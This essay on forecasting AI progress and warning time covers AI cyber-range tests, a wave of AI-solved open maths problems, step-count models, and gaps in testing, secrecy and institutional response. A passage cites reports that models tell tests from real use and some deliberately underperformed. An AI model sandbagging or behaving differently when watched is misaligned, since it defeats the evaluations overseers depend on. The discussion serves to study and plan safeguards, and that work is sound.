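| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
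| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Between the two Astra models, the success rate didn't change, but time and cost both fell by nearly two-thirds. The pass rate didn't reflect this progress above the threshold, and it could equally have missed progress below it. A small improvement would have been enough to pass if GPT-5.6 Sol usually got within a step or two of the end, but the improvement must have been large if it never got past the first defences.

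Two other facts suggest that ability really did rise quickly. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to break into an easier AISI network, which was small and weakly defended. Progressing from that to breaking into a hardened network took about seven months, even though AISI had spent five months building the harder test. AISI also saw the Astra models do things it hadn't seen in earlier tests. According to Constantin, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

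Some test conditions made the attack easier. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. This matters for judging how dangerous the models are in practice, but it can't explain the gap between models unless GPT-5.6 Sol faced harder conditions.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the people who designed the test had expected the network to hold out for much longer. So whether the underlying ability grew gradually or jumped, specialists with access to the models had not predicted when it would cross this threshold.

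### A hundred open problems

Mathematics is the most striking case. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

A proof is also a pass-or-fail result, and lists of open problems add a threshold because they exclude everything people have already solved. An AI system can therefore improve through almost the whole range of human ability without solving any problem on the list. Suppose the hardest problem that people have solved has a difficulty of 100, and 100 open problems are evenly spaced in difficulty from 100 to 150. An AI system that starts at 60 and improves steadily by 20 points a year solves nothing on the list for two years,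 then 40 problems in the third.

The number of attempts also rose sharply. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that 63 per cent of the 372 results were full solutions. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems attempted. Leech et al. very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost the same, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million. At that price a company can try thousands of problems that mathematicians had no time for, and get many results even if most attempts fail.

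Some of the earlier progress was slow enough to follow as it happened. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month. Some had been solved years earlier but were still listed as open, so this rate overstates how quickly people were finding new solutions.

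Thresholds and extra attempts probably can't explain everything. If AI had only just passed the best mathematicians, it should have solved mostly easier open problems that people had neglected, but the results include the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had worked on since 1859. Sixteen months earlier, the main news had been that AI systems matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A famous problem isn't necessarily hard for a machine, but it seems likely that AI's mathematical ability rose unusually fast in 2026 and that the threshold made the rise look even more abrupt.

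Researchers could check this by giving models from 2024, 2025 and early 2026 the same 4,000 problems, with the same amount of computing for each attempt. The older models finished training before the new proofs appeared, so they couldn't have learned the answers. If the success rate rose gradually from one model to the next, that would suggest a threshold. If it stayed near zero and then jumped, researchers could test the models on a second set of problems that people had already solved, but whose solutions weren't in the older models' training data. The results would show whether those models had been improving below the threshold.

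## How much warning lumpy or smooth progress gives

If powerful AI depends on a single leap with an average wait of 200 years, as in Hanson's example, the chance that it comes next year is about half a per cent. After a century without the leap, the chance for the following year is still about half a per cent. Nothing beforehand shows that the leap is near, so waiting for a sign doesn't help people get safeguards ready in time.

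Hanson instead expected progress to come in many steps. He told AI Impacts that less lumpy progress would make AI's arrival date vary less around its average.

### One step or many

Suppose *k* equal steps remain before AI gains some dangerous capability. Researchers have to take the steps in order, and each comes at random after an average wait of *T*/*k* years, so the whole path averages *T* years. The waits are independent, so their variances add up to *k* × (*T*/*k*)², or *T*²/*k*. The standard deviation is therefore 1/√*k* of *T*. Hanson's illustration of 10 per cent either way would need about 100 steps.

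The table shows the chance that the capability arrives within a given time when the average wait is 20 years.

| Years from now | One step | Four steps | Sixteen steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2% | 0.0005% |
| 10 | 39% | 14% | 0.8% |
| 15 | 53% | 35% | 16% |
| 20 | 63% | 57% | 53% |

For example, researchers on the four-step path complete an average of one step every five years. The chance that they complete all four within five years is 1 − *e*^−1(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6), or 1.9 per cent.

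A path with many steps also lets people track progress towards the capability. But the last of sixteen steps takes only 15 months on average, so someone who waits for the fifteenth step before starting a long project will probably finish too late. If a safeguard takes five years to build, its builders have to start with about eight steps left, when the capability is ten years away on average, to have a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time. On the four-step path, they would have to start before the first step is complete, because with three steps left the chance of finishing too late is already 8 per cent.

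### When the count is wrong

The low chances in the table are reassuring only to someone who knows how many steps remain. Suppose an observer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that sixteen steps remain and a 20 per cent chance that only one does. If one step remains, the chance of arrival within five years is 22 per cent, so her overall chance is 20 per cent of that, or about 4.4 per cent. Almost all of it comes from the case she considers unlikely.

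Hanson thought experts could judge well enough how far a field still had to go. He argued that if a field has taken many years to get halfway, it is much less likely to finish in the next five years than a constant yearly chance would suggest. This is right if researchers can tell when they are halfway.

Outsiders may also miss steps. If a company has secretly completed three of four steps, the capability has a 63 per cent chance of arriving within five years, but an outsider who thinks all four remain will put the chance at 2 per cent. Even when nobody is hiding anything, the outsider has to revise her estimate as time passes. After 15 years without the capability, the chance that the four-step path will be completed in the next five is 33 per cent.

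Faster research weakens the reassurance most, because small steps make the arrival date predictable only if the speed of research is also predictable. If research doubled in speed today, the next five years would bring as much progress as ten years at the old speed, so the five-year chances would be those in the table's second row. If it became four times as fast, they would be those in the last row, rising from 22 to 63 per cent on the one-step path and from 0.0005 to 53 per cent on the sixteen-step path.

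### Steps of unequal size

Advances differ in size, so one large advance might achieve as much as many small ones. Suppose the gap between today's systems and a dangerous capability is ten times the size of the smallest advance, and that sizes follow a power law with tail index α. The chance that the next advance closes the gap alone is 10^−α, which is 0.1 per cent for an index of 3 and 20 per cent for an index of 0.7. These indices are close to those Silverberg and Verspagen found for patent citations and financial returns, but they are only illustrations here, and nobody has measured the index for AI.

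With an index of 3, the average advance is 1.5 times the smallest, and it would usually take about seven advances to close the gap, so people could follow most of the progress. With an index of 0.7, there is a 49 per cent chance that one of the next three advances closes the gap alone. People could still get more warning than this suggests if an idea's benefits grow with training budgets, as the transformer's did.

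### Late sight of new models

Smooth progress gives warning only to people who can see it. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer the public. The companies also know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, but they disclose little of this.

This secrecy matters more for some dangers than for others. Criminals can't use a model that nobody has released or stolen, so holding it back delays both their misuse and the public's notice of the model. But a model can be stolen, or cause harm through its own actions inside the company, before its release. For those dangers, outsiders lose a month of notice for every month of secrecy. The company can also use the hidden model to build the next one, an advantage similar to that of Yin and Wang's record holders.

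Infrequent testing causes a further delay. If models are tested every six months, one that reaches a warning level just after a test will go unnoticed until the next. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They recommend following many indicators in real time.

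Outside testers also need enough time with each model. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested its capabilities on five tasks. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Short tests can help answer the first question, but answering the second also requires Anthropic's own records, because it covers months of work inside the company.

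Even frequent tests may not reveal everything a model can do. Bengio and colleagues say that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that some have deliberately performed below their ability in experiments. They conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

These delays add up. Suppose a test can first detect a capability at one eighth of the dangerous level, and the capability doubles every four months. The table shows how much notice outsiders would get of a danger that begins inside the company.

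| Change | Average notice left |
|---|---|
| Three doublings at four months each | 12 months |
| The doubling time falls to three months | 9 months |
| Outsiders can test each model only three months after the company builds it | 6 months |
| Tests every six months delay detection by another three months on average | 3 months |

If the capability becomes detectable just after a test, the last delay is six months and there is no warning time left, even though progress in this example is smooth throughout.

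### Forecasts behind the trend

Good forecasts could make up for late tests, but recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

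Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but some of his forecasts were still much too slow. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. The best score was 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Researchers had been further off about original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

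Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether it would stay fast, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. If progress has doubled in speed and stays that fast, someone who does this will expect the next two years to bring three years of progress at the old rate, but they will bring four. He also misjudged how fast low scores would grow. Suppose a test score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in six months. If it keeps gaining 2 percentage points every six months, it will reach 10 per cent two years after the start, but if it keeps doubling it will reach 32 per cent.

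Some forecasts were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario *AI 2027*, which their own group had published. They found that progress on its numerical measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75 per cent. According to Todd, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. So the recent errors don't justify moving every forecast earlier, but they do suggest that forecasters were slow to accept a faster trend in capabilities, the trend that matters most for dangers such as hacking.

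A forecast can also change faster than a plan based on it. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey a year earlier. Anyone who had planned to start a 25-year programme in 2035, to finish by 2060, would have learned that it should have started in 2022.

### AI that speeds up AI research

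AI could speed up research, which would shorten every kind of warning. One sign of this would be AI systems that choose experiments better than people do. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison. The baseline was the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts.

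Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing power to reach the same score. The best models' efficiency had been doubling every 14 months, but since December 2025 it has doubled about every three months.

The final scores, however, showed no acceleration. The two results are compatible if extra experiments bring diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of computing power raises an expert's score by two points, from 50 to 52 and then to 54. A model that scores 54 with the original computing power scores only 8 per cent higher than the expert, but is four times as efficient. Efficiency is more relevant to forecasting the speed of research, because computing power for experiments is scarce. But the models worked on problems that somebody else had chosen, so the test doesn't show whether they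 can find the next important question.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out when such help would make progress keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. This happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is how strongly algorithms improve in response to research effort, *e* is how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and *c* is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. The paper estimates *r* at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It estimates *c* at 6.5, measuring capability on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index. So *e* would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index, which is the gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, would have to make research about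 15 per cent more productive.

Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them four times as productive. The best models gained 16 points over the relevant period, so the compounded gain is 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but the gain per point has been growing.

Progress can speed up a great deal even if the product stays below the threshold of 1, so a product below 1 does not guarantee ample warning. At 9 per cent a point, the product is about 0.56. Each gain in algorithms then leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large, which leads to another in the same proportion, and so on. If the three quantities stay fixed and outside inputs keep growing at the same rate, these gains add up to 1/(1 − 0.56) times the original, so algorithms would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as without the feedback.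 A product of 0.8 would make them improve five times as fast.

Shortages could limit the feedback. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as good ideas, and AI may help with only part of the work. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI learns to improve only the second. Cutting that stage to 5 units reduces the total from 100 to 55, but another tenfold cut reduces it only to 50.5. The paper calls a burst of progress that slows in this way a "growth spurt". Todd's reasons for forecasting too slowly also apply here, because an observer can't easily tell during a spurt how long it will last.

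Google DeepMind's statements in autumn 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October the company published a safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reported that month that the company had seen no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed the model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its growing capabilities.

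Both statements could be true. AI's contribution may have grown in the time between them, or it may have been large without raising the overall speed, for instance if the remaining work became harder. More frequent releases also don't prove faster progress, since a company can divide the same yearly gain among more models. Sarma and colleagues want companies to use a standard measure of how much of their AI research is automated, so that they can share the figures if necessary. They consider this the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains but expect companies to be reluctant to share it.

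### How long institutions take

A few months' warning is useful to a company that can restrict a model the same day, but much less useful to a legislature. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and implement.

The European Commission, for example, proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for many high-risk uses of AI were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Even the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal. If AI's abilities double every four months, the 16-month delay from August 2026 to December 2027 allows four doublings, so the rules would first apply to systems about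 16 times as capable, by that measure, as those of August 2026.

International agreement can take longer still. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for 13 years before agreeing in November 2026 to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two more years to draw up a text and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding.

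Governments knew about the weapons but disagreed about whether to restrict them, and both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules, so a lack of warning doesn't explain those 13 years. Earlier warning helps when people need time to build something or work out what to do, but it may achieve little when they already know about the problem and don't want to act.

Companies have responded faster when they had a plan. In 2025, several companies' tests could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies didn't have to invent a response after seeing these results, and they released the models with extra safeguards. That year, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage such risks. Bengio and colleagues caution that there is little evidence of how well these practices work.

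### Starting early

People who expect a few decisive leaps want general safety research to begin before anyone knows what the decisive system will look like, because waiting is riskier if progress is lumpy. In the table of arrival times, a five-year research programme on the one-step path has a 22 per cent chance of finishing too late if it starts now, and a 39 per cent chance if it starts in five years. On the sixteen-step path, the same five-year delay raises the risk only to 0.8 per cent.

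An observer who gives the one-step path a 20 per cent chance still has reason to care about this difference, because waiting five years adds about four percentage points to the risk of being late. Whether that is enough to justify starting the research now depends on how much harm the research could prevent and whether it would work.

Hanson's complaint about the lack of concrete designs applies here, as does his worry that false alarms damage credibility. His example is space colonisation, whose enthusiasts have said for fifty years that its time has come, and people have learned to ignore them. Sarma and colleagues add that premature rules do harm that is easy to overlook. Such rules can favour large companies over new ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. If the mere possibility of catastrophe were enough to justify precautions,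 it could justify spending almost any amount on them.

Early work can avoid much of this if it doesn't depend on a particular design or date. Sarma and colleagues recommend expertise within government, better ways of testing AI systems, and forums where countries can coordinate. These would be useful whether AI transforms the economy in 2030 or 2050, and even if its methods are quite different from today's. Research is also easier to abandon than a law. Hanson himself suggests a way to preserve credibility. An engineer who says that a pipe will break soon loses trust if it holds, but not one who says only that it could break and ought to be fixed.

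General preparation, such as better tests and more experts, would mainly shorten the time needed to respond once researchers knew what they were dealing with. It wouldn't by itself make an unfamiliar system safe, though.

### Watching and waiting

If progress consists of many small advances, people can save most of their effort for when the problems are concrete. Hanson suggested that they could use a tracking system to judge when to start.

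Hanson proposed job automation as one measure. A US database of about 800 kinds of job includes 20 years of workers' ratings of how automated their jobs are, on a scale from 1 to 5. Hanson had found that 25 fairly ordinary features of a job predicted about half of the variation in these ratings, and that this pattern had hardly changed. A departure from this pattern could show that AI was starting to affect the economy in a new way.

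Employment effects lag behind AI capabilities. By 2026 AI had proved famous conjectures and broken into well-defended test networks, yet its effects on employment were still small. Someone who watched only jobs would have seen little reason to act. A company has to adopt AI, reorganise work around it and train its staff before jobs change, but an attacker can use a new hacking ability as soon as they have access to the model.

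Hanson could reply that he also proposed asking experts how close AI was to solving each of many specific problems. Their estimates would change sooner, although the survey on mathematics suggests that they might be badly wrong. Waiting is also more reasonable for some policies than for others. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments can watch wages and job losses to decide when to expand support for workers, if they have already built the system to deliver it. For security, they propose acting on what a model can do in tests, even before its release.

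### Preparing for a trigger

The third approach is to prepare a response and use it when a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of capability. This suits the view that long periods of refinement alternate with rare resets, because tests can track the refinement and a prepared response saves time after a reset. AI companies call such plans "if-then" commitments. For example, a company might promise that if a model can carry out most of a cyberattack by itself, the company will restrict access to the model until stronger safeguards are ready.

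The trigger has to be set well below the dangerous level of capability. If the capability doubles every *d* months, and detection takes *D* months and the response *R* months, the dangerous level should be at least 2^((*D* + *R*)/*d*) times the trigger level. The table uses a doubling time of four months and a detection delay of six.

| Response time | Required margin |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.4 times |
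| 12 months | 23 times |
| 24 months | 181 times |

If a measure is already prepared and takes a month to put in place, the trigger can be set at nearly a third of the dangerous level. If work on the measure begins only at the trigger and takes two years, the trigger must be set below a hundredth of that level, where a test might detect nothing unusual.

A large enough advance could pass both the trigger and the danger level at once. Suppose the danger level is twice as far from today's systems as the trigger, and the sizes of advances follow a power law. With a tail index of 3, 12.5 per cent of single advances large enough to reach the trigger would also reach the danger level, compared with 62 per cent with an index of 0.7. To reduce that share to 10 per cent, the danger level would have to be 2.2 times as far away as the trigger with an index of 3, and 27 times as far with an index of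 0.7.

No practical margin can rule out such a leap, so there is good reason to test models during training as well as afterwards. An earlier trigger helps, but it restricts more models that would have been harmless. Companies could reduce this problem by attaching less burdensome measures, such as more frequent tests and tighter security, to early triggers and keeping the more burdensome ones for later triggers.

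People may also fail to act when a system reaches the trigger. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing long forecasts if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks, or automates more than half of AI research, but they advise against treating such indicators as automatic triggers. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people dispute what it means once a system reaches it.

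This is a serious objection to vague triggers, but most of those milestones weren't tied to any planned response. Nobody had promised to do anything if a model passed a law exam, for example. A commitment that names the test, the response and the person responsible would be harder to ignore, though a company under pressure from competitors could still abandon it.

Triggers can't replace early work on measures that take years to prepare. A company can withhold a model within days of a worrying test result, so it can wait for one before acting. Governments that need several years to agree on rules have to start negotiating long before any test gives a clear answer, even if the rules will take effect only when a model reaches the trigger.
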